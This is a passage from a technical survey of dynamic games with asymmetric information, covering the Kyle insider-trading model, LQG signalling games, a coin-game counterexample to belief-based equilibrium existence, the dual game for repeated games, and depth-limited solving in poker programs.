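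One way to solve them together is to guess $\beta_1$, find the prices and variances it implies, solve the last round, and compute the insider's best reply. If the first guess is 1, the variance falls to 0.5 and the best reply is 0.453. If market makers instead expect 0.453, the variance falls only to 0.830 and the best reply is 0.984. The next two replies are 0.460 and 0.969. The sequence approaches 0.667, but near the solution each step reduces the error by only about 2 percent. Averaging each guess with its best reply gives 0.727, 0.670 and 0.667 in the first three steps.

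Kyle avoids this search by starting from an arbitrary *final* variance. Given $\alpha_n$ and $\Sigma_n$, the equations for round $n$ reduce to

$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_n^2\sigma^2}{\Sigma_n}\Big)(1-\alpha_n\lambda_n)=\frac12 ,$$

a cubic equation with three real roots, of which only the middle one satisfies the condition for a maximum. In the two-round example, a final variance of 1 leads back to $\Sigma_1=2$ and $\lambda_2=0.707$, then to $\lambda_1=0.785$ and a prior variance of 2.890. The prior variance should have been 1, so we divide all variances by 2.890 and all price impacts by its square root, 1.700. This gives 0.462 and 0.416 again. The trick works because there is only one variance to match. With several types, one scale factor generally can't match all the variances and covariances.

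### Two players with private types

Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, apply the backward and forward passes of the previous section to two players. "LQG" stands for linear-quadratic-Gaussian: types evolve linearly with normal (Gaussian) noise, and costs are quadratic. Each player's type $x^i$ is a list of numbers that only that player sees, while both see all actions. They look for equilibria in which

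$$u^i=L^i x^i+m^i ,$$

where $L^i$ is a matrix and $m^i$ a list of numbers. The public belief about each player then consists of a mean for each component of the type and a covariance matrix.

The value function is quadratic in the player's own type and the two public means. Its coefficients and $L^i$ depend only on the covariances, while $m^i$ is linear in the means. The backward pass therefore needs a table over covariance matrices alone, and each entry requires solving an algebraic matrix equation. Vasal and Anastasopoulos do not prove in general that this equation has a solution, but they give a condition for the case where each action is a single number.

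Unlike the insider's trades, these players' actions aren't mixed with those of noise traders. If a type is a single number and $L^i$ isn't zero, the other player can work out the type exactly from the action. Part of the type stays hidden only when the action has fewer components than the type, or when new noise changes the type afterwards. Suppose a type has two independent components with variance 1 and the action reveals their sum. Each component then has a remaining variance of 1/2. If the components keep 0.9 of their value in the next period and each receives new noise of variance 1, the variance of each becomes $0.81\times0.5+1=1.405$, compared with 1.81 if the action had revealed nothing. A player who puts different weights on the components reveals a different combination, so the covariances again depend on the strategy.

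### When strategies do not affect the variance

The two passes can be run separately if the public belief doesn't depend on strategies, as in the games of Nayyar and colleagues. *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) shows that in the linear-Gaussian version, each covariance matrix follows from the previous one by a fixed formula, so they can all be computed in advance. Only the mean remains as the public state. With quadratic costs, the backward pass then solves a set of linear equations in each period.

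Gupta and colleagues also prove that there is only one belief-based equilibrium if the players don't react too strongly to each other. If each action is a single number, let $r_1$ be the change in player 1's best action, taking future costs into account, when player 1 expects player 2's action to be one unit higher, and define $r_2$ in the same way. The equilibrium is unique if $r_1r_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1 in every period, so that the players' repeated adjustments to each other die out. The proof considers all strategies, not just linear ones, and the equilibrium is linear plus a constant. Under a weaker condition a linear equilibrium still exists, but Gupta and colleagues don't claim that it is the only one.

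Uniqueness holds only among equilibria in which play depends on the public history through the mean, as the paper's example shows. A state $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and each player gets a private signal of it, $y^1$ or $y^2$, with noise of variance 1. Each player then chooses an action, which is added to the state along with some noise. Before the second period, the signals and actions become public. Player 2 then gets a new noisy signal and makes one more adjustment. Both players want the final state to be close to zero, and each is also penalized by the square of each action they take.

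In the last step, player 2's best action is minus half the expected state. Working backward gives the first actions $-\tfrac{5}{59}y^1$ and $-\tfrac{9}{59}y^2$. Here $r_1r_2=1/15$, so this is the only belief-based equilibrium.

But player 2 can also plan to add

$$k\,\big(u^1-g^1(y^1)\big)$$

to the last action, where $u^1$ is what player 1 did and $g^1(y^1)$ is what player 1 was supposed to do. The added term is zero as long as player 1 complies, so it costs player 2 nothing. It still changes what player 1 wants to do in the first period. For every value of $k$ except $-59/22$, there is a Nash equilibrium with

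$$g^1(y^1)=-\frac{10k+5}{22k+59}\,y^1,\qquad g^2(y^2)=-\frac{2k+9}{22k+59}\,y^2 .$$

As $k$ grows, player 1's action approaches $-0.455\,y^1$, compared with $-0.085\,y^1$ when $k=0$. Player 1 thus does far more of the work. Player 1's expected cost rises from 1.846 to 2.197, while player 2's falls from 2.138 to 2.013. (The paper prints 1.832 and 2.092 for $k=0$, which leaves out the cost of the first actions.)

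These extra equilibria rely on a threat that player 2 wouldn't want to carry out. After a deviation by player 1, the best last action is still minus half the expected state, so any plan with $k\neq0$ fails the requirement that strategies be optimal after every history. The threat also requires player 2 to see player 1's action. Gupta and colleagues report that the game has only one Nash equilibrium if the actions stay private.

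### Iterating between the two passes

If players see neither each other's signals nor each other's actions, there is almost no public history, and each player has to estimate the other's estimate. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) proposes an approximate method for zero-sum games of this kind. The forward pass takes the players' strategies as given and computes how accurate their estimates of the state will be. The backward pass takes the estimation rules as given and computes new strategies. The algorithm alternates between the two passes until their results stop changing. If it converges, the result solves both sets of equations, but there is no proof that it always converges.

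The method assumes that both players know the model, including the precision of each other's measurements. Each player's action is a linear function of an estimate with no more dimensions than the state, so players can't store their whole history. The most restrictive assumption is that each player expects the other's estimate to equal their own, so they don't have to track further beliefs about each other's beliefs.

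That can be quite wrong. Suppose the state has mean 0 and variance 1, the first player sees it exactly, and the second sees it with noise of variance 1. The second player's best estimate is half of what they see. If the state is 2, the first player should therefore expect the second's estimate to be 1, but the method uses 2.

Guan and colleagues test the method on a pursuit game in which both players get noisy measurements of their relative position. They compare its average cost with that of a slower method that allows beliefs about beliefs of any order. The costs differ by 1 percent when both players measure equally well. When one player sees almost perfectly and the other sees almost nothing, the costs differ by 8 percent if the pursuer has the better view and 4 percent if the evader does. The strategies can differ much more than the costs.

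### Are there nonlinear equilibria?

An equilibrium found by considering only linear strategies can still be an equilibrium when nonlinear strategies are allowed. In the insider's game, if prices are linear in the orders, the insider's problem is quadratic, so a linear order is better than any nonlinear one. But there could also be equilibria in which market makers expect a nonlinear strategy and set nonlinear prices in response. Kyle suspected that there are none but couldn't prove it. Later work ruled them out for a single auction, at least if the insider's order is a deterministic and piecewise smooth function of the value.

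In the equilibria of Vasal and Anastasopoulos, too, a linear strategy is a best reply to a linear strategy, but other equilibria may exist. *Linear Equilibria for Dynamic LQG Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2019) notes that linear strategies are not optimal in general for LQG teams, although they are for some information structures. A team's best strategies are also an equilibrium, because no member can improve on them alone. If those strategies are nonlinear, a search among linear ones will miss that equilibrium. Guan and colleagues use a weaker definition of equilibrium, which considers only deviations to other linear strategies.

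Without normal distributions, linear strategies lose their special role, but an equilibrium may still exist. Kühn and Lorenz (2023), in *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games*, study a version of the insider's game with finitely many possible orders. They prove that it has a sequential equilibrium whenever asset values and noise trades can also take only finitely many values. Their proof treats all the rounds as one static problem, so it doesn't need backward induction.

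## Why can the recursion have no solution?

A game with finitely many periods, types and actions always has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if players remember everything they have seen and done. But it may have no equilibrium in which play depends only on the public belief and each player's current type. The backward pass then reaches a belief at which no prescriptions solve the stage equation, so there is no value at that belief to use in solving the previous period.

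The usual existence proof, which Ouyang and colleagues outline, first requires every player to take every action with at least some small probability. Expected payoffs then change smoothly with the strategies, so a standard fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium of the restricted game. As the small probability shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original game. Its strategies specify behaviour separately for each history. Because the proof doesn't use beliefs as a state, it doesn't guarantee that players behave alike after two histories that produce the same belief.

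### Two kinds of jump

The same theorem does not apply directly to each step of the recursion, because a small change in the expected strategies can make the payoffs in a single stage jump.

Some of these jumps come from Bayes' rule when the probability of an action reaches zero. Take a seller whose product is good or bad with equal probability. If a good seller offers a warranty with probability 0.002 and a bad one with probability 0.001, a warranty raises buyers' belief that the product is good from 1/2 to 2/3. Swapping the two probabilities changes each by only 0.001, but a warranty then lowers the belief to 1/3.

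Other jumps come from the next period's values. In the channel game of Ouyang and colleagues, a device's value can jump when the belief about it crosses 2/3. The other device's behaviour changes abruptly at that point, even though the belief changes smoothly.

### A coin that Alice can turn over

Tang and colleagues give a two-period game in which jumps of the second sort leave no solution. They label the states and actions $+1$ and $-1$, but the game is equivalent to one with a coin. The coin shows heads or tails with equal probability, and only Alice sees it. She either turns it over or leaves it, and earns a small bonus $c$ for leaving it. Bob sees whether she turned the coin, but not the coin itself, and guesses which side is now up. He pays Alice 2 if he guesses tails and the coin shows heads, and 1 if he guesses heads and it shows tails. Bob also pays the bonus, so the game is zero-sum.

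Let $q$ be Bob's belief that the coin shows heads after Alice's move. He loses $2q$ on average if he guesses tails and $1-q$ if he guesses heads. He therefore guesses tails if $q$ is below 1/3, guesses heads if $q$ is above 1/3, and is indifferent at 1/3. As $q$ rises past 1/3, Alice's value drops from 2 to 0 if the coin shows heads and rises from 0 to 1 if it shows tails.

Set $c=0.1$. Let $t$ be the probability that Bob guesses tails after Alice turns the coin, and $l$ the probability that he guesses tails after she leaves it. Alice's expected payoffs are as follows.

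| The coin first shows | Alice turns it | Alice leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | $2t$ | $0.1+1-l$ |
| Heads | $1-t$ | $0.1+2l$ |

Because the game is zero-sum, Alice's equilibrium strategies are the ones that guarantee her the most when Bob replies as well as he can. If she turns tails with probability $a$ and leaves heads with probability $b$, she is guaranteed

$$\frac{c}{2}(1-a+b)+\min\Big\{a,\frac{1-b}{2}\Big\}+\min\Big\{b,\frac{1-a}{2}\Big\}.$$

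The minimum in each bracket is Bob's choice between guessing tails and guessing heads. For $c=0.1$, the expression has a single maximum at $a=b=1/3$, where it equals about 0.717. Always leaving the coin guarantees only 0.6.

In every equilibrium, Alice makes the coin end up heads with probability 1/3, whichever side it showed at first. She turns it half the time overall, and Bob learns nothing about the side now facing up from whether she turned it. He believes it is heads with probability 1/3 whether or not she turned it, so he is indifferent.

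Alice must be indifferent too, since she randomises whichever side she sees. Setting the two payoffs in each row of the table equal gives

$$2t+l=1.1,\qquad t+2l=0.9,$$

and so $t=0.433$ and $l=0.233$. Bob has to guess tails more often after a turn, to make up for the bonus Alice gave up.

A belief-based strategy can't do this, because Bob has the same belief in both cases and no private type, so he must use a single probability $\beta$ for both. The two conditions become $3\beta=1+c$ and $3\beta=1-c$, which contradict each other unless $c$ is zero. If Bob used 1/3, for example, Alice would earn 0.1 more by leaving the coin whichever side it showed. She would always leave it, so his belief would be 1/2 instead of 1/3.

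Bob loses none of his own payoff by remembering only the belief. The bonus is already paid when he guesses, and both guesses give him an expected loss of 2/3. Alice's action matters only because his response to it determines whether she was willing to randomise. In the chain-store game, an indifferent entrant also had to randomise in the proportion that kept the monopolist indifferent, but the recursion's entry at that belief had to satisfy only one condition. Here, two histories lead to the same belief but require different entries.

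The same failure occurs for any prior probability of heads strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, because Alice's indifference conditions don't involve the prior and Bob therefore needs the same two probabilities. With a prior of 0.4, for instance, Alice turns tails with probability 1/9 and leaves heads with probability 2/3, and Bob's belief is again 1/3 after either move. If the game had an earlier period whose actions could lead to any of these priors, a third of the belief table for that period's continuation would be empty.

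With $c=0.1$, the failure does not depend on how beliefs are set after unexpected actions, because Alice takes each action half the time and Bayes' rule fixes every belief that matters. With a larger bonus, the choice of these beliefs can matter. For $c=0.4$ and a fair coin, Alice always leaves the coin in equilibrium, Bob's belief stays at 1/2, and he guesses heads. To keep her from turning the coin, he must guess tails with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 if she turns it, which he will do only if his belief is exactly 1/3. The convention of Vasal and colleagues for unexpected actions sets his belief after a turn to 1/2, so the recursion again has no solution. The more permissive rule of Ouyang and colleagues allows a belief of 1/3, and the recursion then has a solution.

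### A conjecture and a claimed proof

Ouyang and colleagues conjectured in 2015 that their model always has a belief-based equilibrium, though they knew that the jumps rule out the standard proof. They reduced the conjecture to the condition that at least one perfect Bayesian equilibrium prescribes the same play after any two public histories that lead to the same belief. The coin game violates this condition.

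*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) offers a proof of existence for the closely related model of Vasal and colleagues, who had left the question open. The coin game belongs to that model. Alice's type is the side facing up, and how it changes depends only on her type and action. Bob's type has a single value, and everyone sees all actions. So the theorem and the example can't both be right.

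The proof uses the usual method with one additional restriction. Every action must have a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, which removes the jumps in Bayes' rule. The players' strategies must also prescribe the same play after any two public histories that lead to the same belief under those strategies. Vasal argues that the set of strategies satisfying these restrictions is compact, which requires that the limit of any convergent sequence of permitted strategies also be permitted. The proof then applies a fixed-point theorem to this set and lets $\varepsilon$ go to zero.

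The coin game shows that the set isn't closed. Suppose Alice turns tails with probability 0.35 instead of 1/3, and still leaves heads with probability 1/3. Bob's belief in heads is then 0.344 after a turn and 0.339 otherwise. Because these beliefs differ, the restriction allows him to guess tails with probability 0.433 in one case and 0.233 in the other. The same behaviour is allowed for every value slightly above 1/3, but it is forbidden at 1/3 because the two beliefs coincide there.

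The error is in the second part of the paper's first lemma. For each pair of histories, the lemma takes the union of the strategies that produce *different* beliefs and those that prescribe the same play. Strategies that produce equal beliefs form a closed set, so those that produce different beliefs form an open set, and the union of an open set and a closed set need not be closed.

The fixed-point theorem also needs a convex set, in which the average of two permitted strategies is itself permitted. The proof doesn't check this condition, which fails too. For example, when Bob's probabilities are 0.433 and 0.233, Alice is permitted to turn tails with probability 0.35 or 0.317, but not with their average, 1/3.

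The recursion can also fail while $\varepsilon$ is still positive. All the equilibrium probabilities in the coin game are at least 0.233, so a minimum of 0.01 changes nothing and the restricted game still has no belief-based equilibrium. Requiring small mistakes smooths out Bayes' rule but leaves the jump in Bob's behaviour at 1/3. Vasal notes that numerical solutions show discontinuous payoffs in the stage equations, and suggests comparing the result with known existence theorems for discontinuous games. The paper also cites a 2017 thesis for existence in zero-sum games, but the coin game is zero-sum, so any such result must rely on conditions that the coin game doesn't meet.

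Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2021; journal version 2023) refuted the conjecture in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing*. Hamidreza Tavafoghi and Demosthenis Teneketzis, two of the three people who had made the conjecture, co-wrote the paper. The counterexample is the coin game with an empty period between Alice's move and Bob's. The paper's public state includes the most recent actions, so without the empty period Bob would know whether Alice had turned the coin. The 2024 version drops the extra period and uses the belief alone.

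The team paper also cites an example that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole presented in 2013, two years before the conjecture. In their example, players have fixed private types, and no equilibrium exists in strategies based on a summary of the history and beliefs about types. There, too, players need information that no longer affects anyone's payoff.

### Games that do have a solution

If strategies don't affect the public belief, the argument of Nayyar and colleagues guarantees a solution at every step. There are a few narrower guarantees for games in which strategies can affect the belief.

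Ouyang and colleagues prove that a solution exists when types change independently of the players' actions and a player's own type affects only the other players' payoffs. A player in such a game has no direct reason to let actions depend on their own type. If everyone expects actions to reveal nothing, no action can change what others believe, so the player has no indirect reason either. The proof constructs an equilibrium in which all players ignore their own types. It avoids the jumps by avoiding signalling, so it is of little help in the games for which the recursion was designed. The team paper extends this result to teams.

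That paper's other condition restricts who can affect whom. Suppose an arrow runs from player $j$ to player $i$ if $j$'s type or action directly affects $i$'s payoff, $i$'s next type or the public news about $i$. A solution exists if every loop of arrows connects only players whose types become public at the end of each period. (The public state here again includes the latest actions.) A player's hidden type is then useful only to people who can't affect that player, so the player doesn't care how much an action reveals. For example, a farm's sales may reveal the size of its harvest to a distant speculator. If the speculator's bets don't affect the farm, the farm can sell as if nobody were watching. Alice and Bob don't meet the condition, because her coin affects his payoff, his guess affects hers, and her coin stays hidden.

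These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the channel game, a device's packet affects its own payoff and each device affects the other, yet Ouyang and colleagues find a solution. So far there seems to be no simple way to tell such games from the coin game without trying to solve them.

### Summaries that do not depend on strategies

A broader guarantee is possible if players summarise the history in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's strategy, such as by the last three actions or the number of times a rival has bid low. The public belief in a signalling game doesn't qualify, because it depends on the players' strategies.

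Let $k^i_t$ be player $i$'s summary in period $t$, which the player can compute from the previous summary and the latest news, and let $h^i_t$ be everything the player knows. Tang and colleagues call the players' summaries *mutually sufficient* if the following holds for each player $i$ whenever all the others rely on their own summaries:

$$\mathbb P(k^i_{t+1}\mid h^i_t,a^i_t)=\mathbb P(k^i_{t+1}\mid k^i_t,a^i_t),\qquad \mathbb E[R^i_t\mid h^i_t,a^i_t]=\mathbb E[R^i_t\mid k^i_t,a^i_t].$$

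Player $i$ can then predict the next summary and the current payoff as accurately from the summary as from the full record, so the player faces a Markov decision problem and can do equally well using the summary alone. Tang and colleagues prove that every finite game with mutually sufficient summaries has an equilibrium in which all players use them. This holds for both Nash and sequential equilibrium.

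The step that fails in Vasal's proof works here because whether two histories have the same summary is fixed before anyone chooses a strategy. A strategy is therefore a list of probability distributions, one for each summary, and the set of all such lists is closed and convex. In the coin game, by contrast, a tiny change in Alice's strategy could give the same summary to two histories that Bob had been treating separately.

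The theorem covers several familiar cases. If everyone sees the state, the current state is a mutually sufficient summary, which gives Markov perfect equilibrium. In the model of Nayyar and colleagues, the public belief together with each player's private information is mutually sufficient, because strategies don't affect that belief. In a repeated game without private types, players may use an empty summary, because the past has no effect on payoffs once everyone ignores it.

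But using mutually sufficient summaries can eliminate some equilibria. In the A-or-B game, an empty summary is mutually sufficient, yet it rules out the threat that kept player 1 from taking the extra 0.5. Equilibria still exist, but none gives the players payoffs of 2 and 1.

To keep every equilibrium payoff, a summary has to work no matter how the other players behave. Let $x_t$ be the state and $h^{-i}_t$ everything the other players know. A summary is *unilaterally sufficient* for player $i$ if, for all strategies $g$,

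$$\mathbb P^{g}(x_t,h_t\mid k^i_t)=F^{g^i}(h^i_t\mid k^i_t)\;\Phi^{g^{-i}}(x_t,h^{-i}_t\mid k^i_t).$$

The factor $F$ depends only on player $i$'s own strategy, and $\Phi$ only on the strategies of the others. Given the summary, the rest of player $i$'s record therefore carries no information about the state, what the others know or how they have been playing, so player $i$ can replace it with a private coin flip. Tang and colleagues make this replacement for one player at a time and show that the strategies remain an equilibrium with the same payoffs. This preserves all Nash and all sequential equilibrium payoffs.

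With independent types and public actions, the entire public history together with the current type is unilaterally sufficient, so players can forget their own past types. Vasal and colleagues had already shown that dropping past types preserves payoffs, but not that the resulting strategies are still an equilibrium. The new result shows that they are. However, the public belief was meant to shorten the public history, and the new result doesn't do this.

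The result also depends on the definition of equilibrium. Under *weak* perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which doesn't restrict beliefs after unexpected moves, even a meaningless coin flip can matter. In an example from Tang and colleagues, player 1 has type $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability and can take 0.2, which reduces player 2's payoff by 1. Both then pick a number from $-1$, 0 and $+1$. Player 2 earns 1 by picking 0 or player 1's type, and player 1 loses 1 if their numbers match. Player 2 can deter player 1 from taking the 0.2 by threatening to pick each number with probability 1/3, which would make player 1 lose 1/3 on average.

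Picking 0 always earns 1, so player 2 is willing to pick another number only if certain that player 1's type is that number. No single belief justifies all three picks, so a strategy that ignores player 2's private coin flip leaves out at least one number, and player 1 can pick that number and take the 0.2 safely. But the weak definition allows player 2 to be certain that the type is $+1$ after heads and certain that it is $-1$ after tails, which makes the threat credible. Sequential equilibrium requires the same belief after heads and tails, which is why the payoff result holds there.

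Neither theorem applies to a public belief that depends on strategies. In 2024, Tang and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any strategy-dependent summary can guarantee that an equilibrium exists, or preserve all the equilibria of the original game.

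## What must be added when the public belief is not enough?

The coin game has no equilibrium in which Bob's guess depends only on his belief, but backward induction on beliefs still solves most of the game. If Bob believes that the coin shows heads with probability $q$, his best guess gives him an expected loss of $\min(2q,1-q)$. One step earlier, Alice chooses how often to turn the coin, knowing which beliefs each choice produces and Bob's expected loss at each belief. With a fair coin and a bonus of 0.1, this gives the correct value of 0.717 and Alice's correct strategy. It does not determine Bob's strategy, because both guesses give him the same expected loss at a belief of 1/3.

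To find it, Bob also needs to know how much each of Alice's types is due. In equilibrium, Alice expects 0.867 if the coin first shows tails and 0.567 if it first shows heads. Suppose Bob tries to hold each type to that amount, whatever she does. Write $t$ and $l$ again for his probabilities of guessing tails after she turns the coin and after she leaves it. If she turns it, he needs

$$2t\le 0.867,\qquad 1-t\le 0.567,$$

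and only $t=0.433$ satisfies both. If she leaves it, he needs

$$0.1+1-l\le 0.867,\qquad 0.1+2l\le 0.567,$$

which leaves only $l=0.233$. These are Bob's equilibrium probabilities.

| Alice's move | Bob's belief in heads | Still due if the coin now shows heads | Still due if it now shows tails | Average still due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned the coin | 1/3 | 0.867 | 0.567 | 0.667 |
| Left the coin | 1/3 | 0.467 | 0.767 | 0.667 |

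Both rows have the same belief and the same average, so a table of values for each belief can't distinguish them, but the amounts due to each type can.

Bob can work out these amounts from the value function. Against any fixed strategy of his, each type of Alice has a best achievable payoff. The average of these two payoffs, weighted by the prior, is a straight line in $\pi$, the prior probability of heads, and its endpoints are the payoffs themselves. This line is never below the value of the game, and if the strategy is optimal, the line is tangent to the value function at the actual prior. For $\pi$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the value is $0.867-0.3\pi$. Extending this line to $\pi=0$ and $\pi=1$ gives 0.867 for the tails type and 0.567 for the heads type.

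### One informed player

This method works for a whole class of games, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began to study in the 1960s. Two players with opposed interests play the same game repeatedly, and only one of them knows a type $k$ that never changes. Both see all actions, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, give the recursion for the value with $n$ rounds left:

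$$V_n(p)=\max_x\min_y\Big\{\sum_{k,a,b}p(k)\,x(a\mid k)\,y(b)\,R(k,a,b)+\sum_a \mathbb P(a)\,V_{n-1}(p_a)\Big\}.$$

Here $x$ is the informed player's prescription, $y$ the uninformed player's mix of actions, $R$ the informed player's payoff, and $p_a$ the belief after action $a$. The belief is updated using whichever $x$ the informed player chooses, as if she had announced it. In the warranty game, a seller could profit from announcing her prescription. In a zero-sum game, announcing an optimal strategy neither helps nor hurts, because the most a player can guarantee herself equals the least her opponent can hold her to. The recursion therefore needs no fixed-point equation, and it always has a solution.

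For example, a host knows which of two boxes is marked, and a guest considers both equally likely. In each of two rounds, the host and guest each pick a box at the same time. Only after the game ends does the guest pay the host 1 for each round in which both picked the marked box.

With one round left, the guest picks the box that is less likely to carry the mark, so $V_1(p)=\min(p,1-p)$. In the first round, suppose the host picks the marked box with probability $s$. This earns $s/2$ on average, and the guest's belief that the host picked the marked box becomes $s$. The total is

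$$\frac{s}{2}+\min(s,1-s),$$

which is largest at $s=1/2$, where it equals 0.75. (Treating the two boxes differently only lowers it.) The host should pick at random first and use the information only in the second round. Picking the marked box straight away would earn just 0.5, since the guest would then avoid it.

After a random pick, the guest's belief is still 1/2. But if the guest played the second round the same way after either pick, the host could pick the marked box in the first round without losing anything in the second, and at least one type would gain by doing so. So this simple game has no belief-based equilibrium either.

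The guest can solve the problem by tracking how much payoff each type of host must still receive. Each type must receive 0.75 in total, and the guest picks at random in the first round. Suppose the host picks box 1. If box 1 has the mark, the host has received 0.5 on average and must receive another 0.25. If box 2 has it, the host has received nothing and must still receive 0.75. The guest gives each type the remaining amount on average by picking box 1 with probability 0.25 in the second round.

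### The dual game

Bernard De Meyer turned this bookkeeping into a recursion of its own, the *dual game*, which *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* introduced in 1996. Imagine that the informed player may choose her type but must pay a price $x_k$ for type $k$. Let $r_k(a,y)$ be what type $k$ expects from action $a$ in the current round if the uninformed player mixes according to $y$. The value of the dual game with $n$ rounds left is

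$$w_n(x)=\min_y\max_a\,w_{n-1}\big(x-r(a,y)\big),\qquad w_0(x)=\max_k\,(-x_k).$$

If the prices are the amounts due to the types, $w_n(x)$ is the smallest bound the uninformed player can guarantee on any type's excess over its amount. If $w_n(x)$ is zero or less, he can keep every type's payoff at or below its amount. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, restate that an optimal strategy for the uninformed player in the dual game is also optimal in the original game if the prices come from a tangent to the value function at the prior.

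The two players thus keep different records. The informed player updates the belief, using only her own strategy and actions. The uninformed player updates the amounts due, using his own mix and the actions he has seen her take. He subtracts the payoff that his mix allows on average, whichever action he actually took, so neither player has to remember the uninformed player's past actions. He also doesn't have to guess the informed player's strategy, which he would need to compute a belief. Li and Shamma explain that the belief can't serve as his sufficient statistic because it depends on her strategy.

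With discounting, where the current round has weight $1-\delta$ and the rest of the game has weight $\delta$, the uninformed player updates the accounts by subtracting $(1-\delta)\,r(a,y)$ and dividing the remainder by $\delta$. For games without a last round, Li and Shamma prove that the value recursion is a contraction, which it need not be in general games. Behaviour can still switch abruptly when future payoffs change, but the value can't change by more than those payoffs do.

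If the type can change, as Alice's coin does, subtraction is not enough. In *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017), the uninformed player chooses both a mix for the current round and a new list of amounts for each action the informed player might take. Each of the two rows in Bob's table is such a list.

When both players have private types, each must track both a belief and the payoffs due to the rival's types. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton point out that a recursion for the value still exists, but neither player can use it to construct a strategy, because the public belief also depends on the rival's strategy. If the types are independent, the belief each player tracks is about their own type. A player may also plan to allow the rival a higher payoff after some of the player's own actions and a lower one after others, provided the average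 equals the payoff due.

When types are correlated, a player must also keep a list of weights, one for each type the rival could be. Suppose a firm has low costs with probability 0.8 if its rival has low costs and 0.2 if its rival has high costs. The firm then makes a bid that only a low-cost firm would make. That bid was four times as likely against a low-cost rival as against a high-cost one, so what the firm allows afterwards counts four times as much towards the low-cost type's account. The firm has to carry the weights 0.8 and 0.2 forward. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton call the need for these weights the most surprising aspect of their result.

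### Very long games

In a long game, the informed player must decide how much information to reveal. If box 1 has the mark with probability $p$, a host who ignores the mark can guarantee $u(p)=p(1-p)$ per round, or 0.25 at $p=1/2$. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value is the *concavification* of $u$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. Here $u$ is itself concave, so knowing which box has the mark adds almost nothing to the host's average payoff in the long run. At $p=1/2$, the host averages 0.5 per round in a one-round game and 0.375 in a two-round game, and the average approaches 0.25 as the number of rounds grows.

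The conclusion reverses if the host instead has to pay 1 whenever both pick the marked box. Ignoring the mark then gives $u(p)=-p(1-p)$, which is $-0.25$ at 1/2. The concavification is the straight line between the endpoints of $u$, which is zero everywhere. The host gets zero by always picking the unmarked box, even though this reveals to the guest which box is marked.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends half of this result to games whose payoff is some other feature of long-run play, such as how much profits fluctuate, provided that changing finitely many rounds does not affect the payoff. The informed player can still guarantee the concavification and no more, and needs to reveal information only once, at the start.

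The uninformed player is worse off than in Aumann and Maschler's games, where his strategy tracks a list of payoffs, one for each type. Without a payoff in each round, he cannot keep that list. Castellon Koltun and colleagues have him track the belief instead and change his strategy whenever the belief has moved far enough. He must know the informed player's strategy to compute the belief, so he can respond this way to any given strategy but may not have a single strategy that works against all of them. They construct a game where no such strategy exists, and the game therefore has no value.

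### Promised payoffs in general games

When players' interests aren't opposed, the amounts due become promises that players must keep exactly, and many promises may be possible. Around 1990, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed a recursion for these promises in repeated games where players see only noisy signals of each other's actions. In 2001, Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota extended this recursion to games with hidden types that change over time, where the possible promises also depend on beliefs.

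For each public belief $\pi$, the backward pass now computes a set $W_t(\pi)$ instead of a single value function. Each member of the set lists one payoff for every type of every player. A list belongs to $W_t(\pi)$ if we can choose prescriptions for the current period and, for each combination of actions, a promised list from the next period's set at the updated belief, such that the prescriptions are optimal given these promises and produce the listed payoffs. During play, the state is the belief together with the currently promised list.

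The entry game already needed a simple version of this at its threshold beliefs. In the coin game, the set at a belief of 1/3 contains every payoff pair $(2t,\,1-t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, where the first payoff is for heads and the second for tails. A table with one entry per belief must use the same $t$ whenever that belief arises, whereas adding a promise allows $t = 0.433$ after a turn and $t = 0.233$ otherwise.

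Promises can also restore threats that a belief about types doesn't record. In the A-or-B game, the promise is (2, 1) if player 1 leaves the extra 0.5 and (1, 2) if player 1 takes it, so player 1 leaves it.

In a finite game with independent types and public actions, the payoff sets in this recursion are never empty, provided it allows any reasonable belief after an unexpected action. The sequential equilibrium of Tang and colleagues, in which players forget only their own past types, specifies a belief and a payoff for every type after each history, so its payoffs belong to the sets at every stage.

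### Rock, paper and doubled scissors

Designers of poker programs met the same problem. A chess program can look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of each position it reaches. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) show in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* why this method fails when moves or cards are hidden. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 2 points if either player chose scissors and 1 point otherwise. Player 1 chooses first, in secret. In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2.

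Against this mix, each of player 1's moves is worth 0. A program that searches one move ahead and gets three zeros can't determine from them that it should mix 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, because always playing scissors would also be worth 0.

For player 1, values that depend on the belief are enough. If player 1 mixes rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, player 2 can hold player 1 to

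$$\min\{\,p-2s,\;\;2s-r,\;\;2r-2p\,\},$$

where the terms correspond to replying with rock, paper and scissors. The minimum is 0 only if $r=p=2s$, which gives the equilibrium mix. Mixing all three equally would cost player 1 a third of a point on average.

Brown and colleagues achieve the same thing without a table of beliefs. Where the search stops, they let the opponent choose among several complete strategies for the rest of the game, but it must make the same choice in all positions it cannot tell apart. In this example, the strategies are the three replies, and each contributes one term to the minimum. In poker, Brown and colleagues found that fewer than ten strategies were enough for excellent play.

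### Keeping promises in a subgame

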